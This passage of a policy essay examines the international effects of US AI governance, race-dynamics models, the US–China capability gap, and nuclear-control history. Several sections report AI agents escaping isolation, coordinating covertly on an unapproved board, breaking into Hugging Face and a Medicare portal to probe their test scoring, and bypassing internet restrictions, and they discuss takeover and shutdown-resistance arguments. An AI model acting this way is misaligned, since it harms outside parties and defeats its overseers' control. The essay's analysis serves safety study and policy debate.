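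The order treated a nurse in Manchester and a military hacker in Beijing alike because both were foreign persons. The Atlantic Council's commission described European governments' fear of an American "kill switch". That fear now has a concrete example, even though the order was aimed at an American company and not at Europe. Philosophers who worry about domination would object even if Lutnick had been right about the danger, because foreign users depended entirely on his judgement. A hospital that had built Fable 5 into its work would be wise to keep a second supplier, and a downloaded Chinese model is attractive because nobody in Washington can turn it off.

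### Rasser's review agency

To avoid another such episode, Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency. It would have the staff and money to check claims like Amazon's, and new legal power to order emergency measures proportionate to the danger. The same process would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and every other developer whose models raised comparable concerns. In June, such an agency might have ordered Anthropic to block the one technique within a few days and left the model otherwise running.

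Critics will say that companies would soon capture the agency or that politicians would control it. Rasser answers that the existing process is already open to both, since one company's untested claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown. His agency would have safeguards against capture. They would have to be strong, because companies would have much to gain from controlling a body that can halt a competitor's product.

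The agency would also need a common way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed one and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. If weaker models could do everything Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, their finding would score close to zero on the first measure. Foreign governments could adopt the scale as a technical standard without accepting American authority.

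Rasser's plan includes a path towards mutual recognition with allies, under which Britain and the United States, for example, could accept each other's tests. Both would save money, and each would have grounds to ask for the other's evidence. An agency that wanted Britain to keep accepting its verdicts would also find it harder to shut down a British hospital's model without giving reasons. Kenya and Brazil would gain less unless the arrangement was open to any country with competent testers.

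### The Medicare portal and the Trail Smelter case

The American framework must also address harm to people who never chose to use the models. In June 2026, the month of the Fable 5 order, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of the intrusion only in September, so for three months it could not check which records or systems the agent had reached, or warn other agencies to look for similar ones.

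Washington acted within about a day when an American company reported that foreigners might misuse a model, yet Australia waited three months to hear that an American company's agent had entered an Australian government system. American officials may not have known about the intrusion either, so the delay does not prove they were indifferent. But the June order does not require developers to notify foreign victims. The Super Intelligence Force has since demanded reporting, which would help Canberra only if Washington passed the information on.

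International law offers Australia some support. From the 1920s, sulphur fumes from a Canadian smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. The United States complained, and both countries agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to pay compensation, and the smelter had to limit its emissions.

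The smelter belonged to a private company, as OpenAI's agents do. International law does not generally treat a private company's acts as acts of the state, but a state can be at fault if it fails to take reasonable care to stop serious harm from its territory. Lawyers call this care due diligence. In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up articles on preventing such harm. Under them, a state should assess risky activities in advance, require authorisation for them and notify countries likely to suffer significant harm.

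Australia would still have a difficult case. Unauthorised access may not count as serious injury if the agent damaged nothing, and the Commission's articles concern harm with physical consequences, such as pollution. States also disagree about how far due diligence applies to computer networks. Australia would need a court to hear the case, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s. The United States would therefore probably have to agree to any hearing, as Canada did over Trail.

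The principle is nevertheless a better basis for obligations than American leadership, because it applies equally to China or France if their companies' agents escape. It requires reasonable care rather than perfect safety, and what counts as reasonable changes as governments learn more. After the Medicare intrusion and the attack on Hugging Face, Washington could hardly claim it had no reason to expect American agents to enter foreign computers. A duty to notify the affected country within, say, 72 hours would be a modest precaution and would not involve a world regulator.

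### Reversals since 2023

Other countries can rely on American protection only if it lasts. President Biden's main order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2023), required developers training models above a very high threshold of computing power to report their plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift in focus since then from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against cyberattacks and other threats.

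In June 2026 he restored some of its ideas in voluntary form. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the change as a move from giving companies a relatively free hand to a more custodial stance. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Newsday. A regulator in Nairobi who had based her procedures on the 2024 American reports would have lost that source in January 2025, and its replacement would have been largely secret.

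The testing has changed less than the orders. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and CAISI has kept working with both companies under Trump. But this continuity depends on people who are easy to remove. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he began leading the centre.

A law would be harder to reverse. In June, OpenAI asked for mandatory testing by CAISI before the most powerful models are released, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, and the signatories of the September accord accept that Congress might one day turn their promises into law. The Democrats' victory in November makes this more likely, but not by much before 2029. Two days after the election, Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re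 Still Doing This* gave them at least 252 of the 435 House seats and 54 of the 100 Senate seats. Winning every race still open would bring them to 277 and 56, but they would need 290 and 67, if every member voted, to override a presidential veto without Republican help.

Investigations are easier, because they need neither Trump's signature nor a two-thirds majority. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will look into what AI companies have done over the past two years. Foreigners could learn more about the unpublished framework from public hearings than they have so far. But members of Congress would still ask the questions that interest American voters, and those might not cover the Medicare portal.

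### National tests that protect foreigners

Washington's best reply is that a test designed to protect Americans can also protect foreigners. When Anthropic retrained its classifier to satisfy American officials, the new version protected users in every country where Fable 5 was available. If the clearinghouse helps a software company fix a flaw in a program used by a rural hospital in Ohio, a hospital in Nairobi that runs the same program can install the same update. A company that stops its agents from breaking into American computers will usually stop them from breaking into Australian ones too, since the same training and monitoring apply to both. Even a president who cares only about Americans has good reason to want safeguards against engineered pandemics and escaped agents to work everywhere.

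The reply is strong, and people abroad would be foolish to refuse a repair because of the motive behind it. A purely national programme may also act faster than one that must consult other states, and Congress is more likely to fund it.

The American framework works best when everyone uses the same product and faces the same danger. Clinics in Tanzania need models that handle Swahili safely, and a test of hacking ability does not help them. Interests can also conflict over a single flaw in widely used software. The National Security Agency both defends American computers and breaks into foreign ones, and the US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for spying. If the flaw is kept secret, hospitals in both Nairobi and Ohio stay exposed. The June order requires the clearinghouse to arrange repairs but has no rule for cases where a spy agency would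 prefer to keep the flaw secret.

Foreigners also have to take the secret parts on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that even for Americans, claims about AI should rest on verifiable evidence, not faith in institutions. Washington could address much of this concern without giving up control. It could publish which models it has tested and what kinds of danger it looked for, while keeping the targets secret. It could let a few foreign experts check the rest in confidence, and promise to tell any government when an American agent has entered its systems.

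## Whether a technological lead makes the world safer

Other countries might accept having no say in American testing if the American lead protected them anyway, as Treasury Secretary Bessent claims. For a lead to do that, four things have to be true:

- It is large enough to be useful.
- It lasts as long as the safety work takes.
- The leader spends it on safety.
- The leader can control what it builds.

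Whether a lead makes the world safer depends on its size, which officials mostly talk about, and on how the leader uses it. A laboratory that is only a week ahead has little time to be careful, but a leader with a two-year advantage would protect nobody if it used that time to build a system it couldn't stop.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much caution a technological lead allows. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

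A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*.

1. The second team has to make up the gap by skipping precautions, so it overtakes only if its own safety level is below *s* − Δ.
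2. If it overtakes by the smallest possible margin, it can expect a payoff of almost *s* − Δ.
3. If it stays behind, the leader wins, and the second team can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Overtaking therefore pays only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, capped at 1, which is the most careful it can be and still win. If it took more precautions, the second team would cut its own and overtake it. Taking fewer would raise the risk of disaster without helping the leader, which would win anyway. The risk of disaster is thus 1 − Δ/*e*, or zero when Δ is at least *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without showing the algebra.

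| Gap Δ | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |

Doubling the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent, which supports the case for a bigger lead. But if the leader doubles its gap in a way that also doubles the enmity, the risk returns to 60 per cent. Only the second team's enmity matters in this calculation, so the safety of an American lead would depend partly on how much Beijing fears an American victory. Export controls may both widen the gap and increase that fear.

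The model also implies that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk, because a team that knows its rival is close behind will cut more corners. Suppose two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) have capabilities that could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.6. The risk averages 80 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities, and 70 per cent if neither knows even its own.

The model leaves out a great deal. Its gap between teams never changes, whereas real followers can copy the leader, and a real leader uses up its advantage by slowing down. The model's leader gives up its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin, but a company that is further ahead can win more customers. The model also assumes that people could control the technology if they took the time, since any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed. The teams can't make agreements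 with each other, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also notes the assumption that a disaster hurts all competitors equally. The model leaves out countries outside the race. Kenya, for example, would suffer from the disaster too, but it has no safety level to choose, and nobody in the model takes its losses into account.

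*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of even a terrible disaster need not make rivals slow down, if the disaster would hit all players and the winner gains a sizeable advantage. As a simplified example, suppose that whoever deploys first runs a risk *p* of a disaster that harms each side by an amount *D*, and that success is worth *W* to the winner and a smaller amount *L* to the loser. Going first is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, and letting the rival go first is worth (1 − *p*)*L* − *pD*. The term *pD* is the same in both, so each side prefers to go first however large *D* is.

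The size of the disaster matters again if one side's restraint would lead the other to hold back too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

### The size of the American lead

Testers usually measure the lead in months. They find the American model that performs about as well as the best Chinese one and count the time between their releases. CAISI uses a method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the model's chance of success depends on the difference between the two.

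In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and in hacking it matched a four-month-old Anthropic model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own comparison the same month. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20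 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI has fewer of these longer tests and treats them as weaker evidence.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 on hacking alone.

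| Tester and date (2026) | Models and tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI found that V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on three sets of mathematics problems, but scored 44 per cent to Opus's 60 on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Developers cannot prepare a model for a test they haven't seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and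 closed models by almost a factor of two.

CAISI measures the gap between Chinese and American models, while Epoch measures the gap between open and closed ones. The two gaps are similar because most of the best open models are Chinese. But a closed Chinese model counts only towards CAISI's measure, and an open American model could narrow Epoch's gap without bringing China's models any closer to America's.

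The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, because it narrows when a follower releases a model and widens when the leader does. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. Even in July, testers found weaknesses that its ranking did not show. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it failed in all 41 attempts to run code of its choice on a target, while the best American models succeeded in about half.

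Some of those who measure the gap between American and Chinese AI have an interest in the result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI, which reported a widening gap in May, probably has a political agenda, and that the company Artificial Analysis's index showed a roughly constant gap. CAISI did, however, commit to its tests before it saw the results. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months in September. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at about 3 per cent. That figure is a poor guide to the gap in time, because when most models score above 95 per cent on a test, their scores may not be able to differ by much more than three points.

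The American lead is probably four to eight months, which is shorter than the year or two Amodei wants for safety research. It might be long enough for companies to fix software flaws that an American model has found. All these figures are measured from a model's release, however, and a laboratory may use a better model internally for months before anyone outside can compare it with others.

### How a lead shrinks

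AISI points out that a developer can no longer ban users or withdraw a model once its parameters are public. The American lead therefore can't stop criminals from using AI to break into a hospital's computers once someone has published a model good enough for the job, even if American companies have much better ones.

Such a model may not be expensive to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build attacks without giving a malicious reason.

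The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in hacking. It cites an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Epoch's broader index suggests a larger gap. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August puts the model level with the American frontier of about February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings could be right, since a model can be unusually good at building attacks and worse at other parts of hacking.

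Defenders may also have less time than the gap between models suggests. When programmers fix a flaw in an open-source browser, they often publish the changed code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the change to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. An American model might find a flaw six months before any Chinese one could, but once the fix is public, users who haven't installed it are exposed.

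The two House committees, relying on public reports, say that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October with a Chinese hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. South Korea is an American ally and a founding member of Pax Silica. If the reports are right, the American lead didn't protect those banks, though the case doesn't prove that the attacker needed AI.

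Distillation also shortens a lead, because the follower gets some of the leader's ability without paying for all the research. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. According to the House committees, the developers hid behind fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries.

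The committees say that much of China's apparent progress comes from copying. This claim may be too dismissive. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called Kimi K3 a genuinely capable model. But to the extent that Chinese companies do copy, each better American model also gives them a better model to copy.

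Stricter controls might lengthen the lead. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Some of these measures also disadvantage countries other than the US and China, because the surest way to prevent outsiders from copying a model is to sell it to fewer outsiders.

### Spending the lead

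In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work for safety reasons. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after that run started. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

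In September an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters.

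These decisions delayed the companies and probably cost them money, so companies are using some of their lead. But the pauses of known length lasted weeks and followed accidents. No company had decided beforehand to use, say, three months of its lead for safety research. A company that is behind can also accept a short delay. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3 to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

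Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models improve, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. One can defend the change, because a careful company that pauses alone may lose its customers to a careless one. The change also fits the race model, in which teams take fewer precautions when the gap between them is smaller.

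A leading American company's closest competitor may be another American company. On Artificial Analysis's ranking of 7 September, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the same score. If the two leading teams in the race model are level, Δ is zero and so is the safety level, however far behind everyone else is. Real companies take more precautions than the model predicts, since they fear lawsuits and many of their engineers care about safety. Still, America's lead over China doesn't give either company a lead over the other. For the companies to use the national lead to spend more time on safety, they would need an agreement, or a law that slowed them all down.

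After Kimi K3 appeared in July, David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, NDTV reported. His argument assumes that the American lead is too small to allow a slowdown. Supporters of American primacy who accept this argument should be able to say how large a lead would allow one.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says she asked people in Washington that question and none had a clear answer. She thinks fear leads people to change the target. When tests show that Chinese models are behind, they point to China's engineers or power stations instead. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian answers that power is of limited use without advanced chips. As for engineers, of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.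 She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as a policy driven mainly by the goal of reaching artificial general intelligence first. A government with that goal tries to slow its rivals and slows itself only for overwhelming reasons. It may therefore build up a lead but never be willing to use it to slow down. Amodei's plan differs because it includes a slowdown, but a government's commitment to that plan would be more credible if officials said in advance how many months' lead would trigger the slowdown.

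### The attack on Hugging Face

Even a government that used its lead well would depend on its own laboratories to control their systems. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found in a brief independent investigation that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

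METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They were not trying to harm Hugging Face for its own sake. They were supposed to show their hacking skills on targets OpenAI had chosen, but they attacked a real company to look for information about their scores. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

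A longer lead over China would not have prevented the agents' escape. It happened during a test of dangerous abilities, which is the kind of work a lead is supposed to leave time for. Being first may even add to the danger, because the leader encounters new kinds of failure before anyone can warn it, while followers can read its accident reports.

However, the attack is poor evidence that American laboratories are worse than Chinese ones. A Chinese company might have had a similar accident and not disclosed it, and Kimi K3 later got past the barriers of a British test. OpenAI can also correct the lapses in basic cybersecurity that the UN panel identified. Its pauses in August and September suggest it used some of its lead to do so.

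Hugging Face, an American company, used GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model, to protect itself from American agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believes the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, finds this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

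### The argument that no lead is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the research institute MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, think that even careful use of a lead would end in disaster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that any country that builds superintelligence with today's methods will lose control of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model does well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably read the model's goals from those numbers. Training can therefore produce a system that behaves well for reasons its makers never intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception.

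A superintelligence with almost any unintended goal could use the energy and materials that people need to live, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It could harm people in these ways without hating them.

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for an AI that can overpower people, because people may not survive its first serious failure. Tests on weaker models can't show whether such an AI is safe, since those models behave as they do partly because they couldn't overpower anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which nobody can go out and repair if the design is wrong.

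If they are right, an American lead only determines which country's laboratory loses control. They want an international treaty to stop further progress towards superintelligence and monitor even small collections of advanced chips. States would have to be willing to uphold it by force if necessary, including by attacking a data centre that broke the ban.

The events of July support part of this argument, because OpenAI's agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them. But people stopped them, and the company learned from the failure. The argument's most disputed claim is that lessons from weaker models won't carry over to much stronger ones. Amodei thinks researchers can study deception in existing models and use what they learn. If he is even partly right, extra time lowers the risk, and a lead that provides time has some value.

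Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion about racing without claiming that disaster is certain. The call for America to race assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), they argue that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, in three ways.

The first danger is war. If China's leaders believe that America is about to gain a decisive advantage, they have a strong reason to strike first, as the theory of mutual sabotage also predicts. The second is loss of control, since a system that could defeat the Chinese army might also be able to resist the engineers who built it, and they would have built it in a hurry. The third is that whoever controlled such a system at home could use it against American democracy. Supporters of a race could avoid all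 three problems by assuming that AI will be less powerful, but then it would matter less who came first.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Which dilemma they face can depend on the risk of losing control. Suppose again that a country values a kept agreement at 3 and a secret, successful race at 4, and assume now that it gets 0 if it loses control. If the probability of losing control is *q*, racing in secret is worth 4(1 − *q*), which is less than 3 once *q* exceeds one quarter. A government that believed the risk was that high would not want to cheat, even if it was sure that nobody would find out.

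A government that believed the risk was high would still need to know that the other government believed it too. If Beijing thought the risk was one in two and Washington thought it was one in ten, Washington would still be tempted to race, and Beijing, expecting that, might race as well.

### If America stopped

Supporters of an American lead reply that the danger won't disappear if the United States steps back. If American companies stopped tomorrow and Chinese companies carried on, the latter would catch up in perhaps eight months, or somewhat later if they had relied on copying. The world would then face the same technology from developers whose models have weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, and anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards.

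This is a convincing objection to stopping alone, but it has less force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty that would stop everyone. To answer them, a supporter of the lead has to show that such a treaty would fail and that building superintelligence first would be less dangerous than trying to negotiate the treaty.

Even if Chinese safeguards are weaker than American ones, racing to build superintelligence first could increase the overall risk by making both countries' projects more dangerous. In a hypothetical case, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if an American company builds the first superintelligence and 40 per cent if a Chinese company does. At an ordinary pace, America has a 60 per cent chance of being first, so the overall risk is 28 per cent. Racing raises that chance to 90 per cent, which would reduce the overall risk to 22 per cent if the projects were no more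 dangerous. If the hurry adds 10 percentage points to the risk from each country's project, the overall risk rises to 32 per cent. If it adds only 3 points, the overall risk falls to 25 per cent. In this example, racing makes the world safer only if the hurry adds less than 6 points.

The break-even point depends on how much more careful the American company is. If neither country knows how to control a superintelligence, the two risks are almost the same, and racing has hardly any benefit to offset its drawbacks. If American companies are far safer and the race barely affects their work, Bessent has a good case. The accidents of 2026, in which American laboratories lost track of their own agents several times, are evidence against the claim that American companies are far safer. CAISI's results on safeguards support that claim, although they concern misuse by customers more than loss of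 control.

A lead might also make a treaty easier for the United States to sign. Suppose both countries stop AI development while America is six months ahead, and China secretly restarts at full speed. If inspectors discovered the project after four months, America would still have a two-month lead in which to decide what to do. China would have no such margin if America cheated, so it would have good reason to demand stricter inspections of American laboratories than America needed of Chinese ones.

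## What happened when one country's standard governed others

The United States once had a much longer lead in a dangerous technology than it now has in AI. For four years after July 1945 it alone had atomic bombs, and it tried to use that monopoly to establish rules for all countries. It later took a leading part in setting standards for banks, aircraft and internet names, with very different results. The European Union is now trying to spread its own AI rules without a comparable lead in the technology.

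Four questions help compare these cases: what gave the standard its force, who could refuse it, who could check the leader, and what ended or changed the arrangement. A few cases cannot establish a general law, and someone else might have chosen shipping or medicines. But they are better evidence than the general claim that technology carries its maker's rules, because historians can trace who followed each standard and why.

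### The nuclear monopoly and the Baruch Plan

American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to be short. In September 1944, two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb almost five years later, in August 1949, which was sooner than most American planners had expected.

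In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced a plan written largely by consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspectors could not police national nuclear industries, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Its inspectors would not have to guess a plant's purpose, because anyone else running a dangerous plant would already be breaking the rules. The authority would also spread its plants among countries so that no single state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

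Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, presented a stricter version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them, according to his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*. A survey of Soviet resources would come first, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

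Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, the veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

Each side feared that the other would abandon the deal halfway. If Baruch's plan had failed after the first step, Washington would have kept its bombs and gained a map of Soviet uranium, and Moscow would have received nothing in return. If Gromyko's had failed after three months, the United States would have had no bombs and no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building some. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the American plan required the Soviets to reveal their scientific progress and their uranium, the only two cards they held, before Washington decided whether to continue.

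In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption. Fairer terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials also did not want to give up their country's bombs.

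Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. One was that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet weaknesses to a likely enemy. They also warn against concluding too much from a single episode.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb let Washington make the first proposal, but the United States could not force Moscow to accept it without a war. Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to cooperation after finding that the bomb did not help him in talks with the Soviets. Nobody outside the United States could check what it did with the weapon, and the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union built its own. The world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

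*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes two warnings that writers on AI have drawn from this history. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks AI companies' main ideas would leak even with the security of Los Alamos, where the atomic bomb was designed, so the leader would have little time for safety work.

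### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments later agreed to a more limited bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons for the time being. All other members promised never to acquire any. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

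The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to build them. A state declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then count fuel rods, take samples, seal containers and install cameras, and compare what they find with the state's records. The agency estimates that a bomb could take as little as eight kilograms of plutonium, so it looks for losses of about that size. The American plan of 1946 had dismissed inspection as a poor means of control, but the IAEA relies on it today, according to the history pages of Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant. However, inspectors missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran before 1991, and many states have since accepted wider inspections.

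Any state can stay out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons. The other members have little power over the five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, which allow only limited inspections of civilian sites and face no deadline for disarming. Nine countries had 12,241 warheads between them in January 2025, nine-tenths of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

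Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. The May 2026 review ended without agreement, as the previous two had. The last agreed document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The main dispute in 2026 was over Iran. Washington accused it of keeping inspectors out of nuclear sites bombed in the 2025 conflict with the United States and Israel, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if members cannot ignore them.

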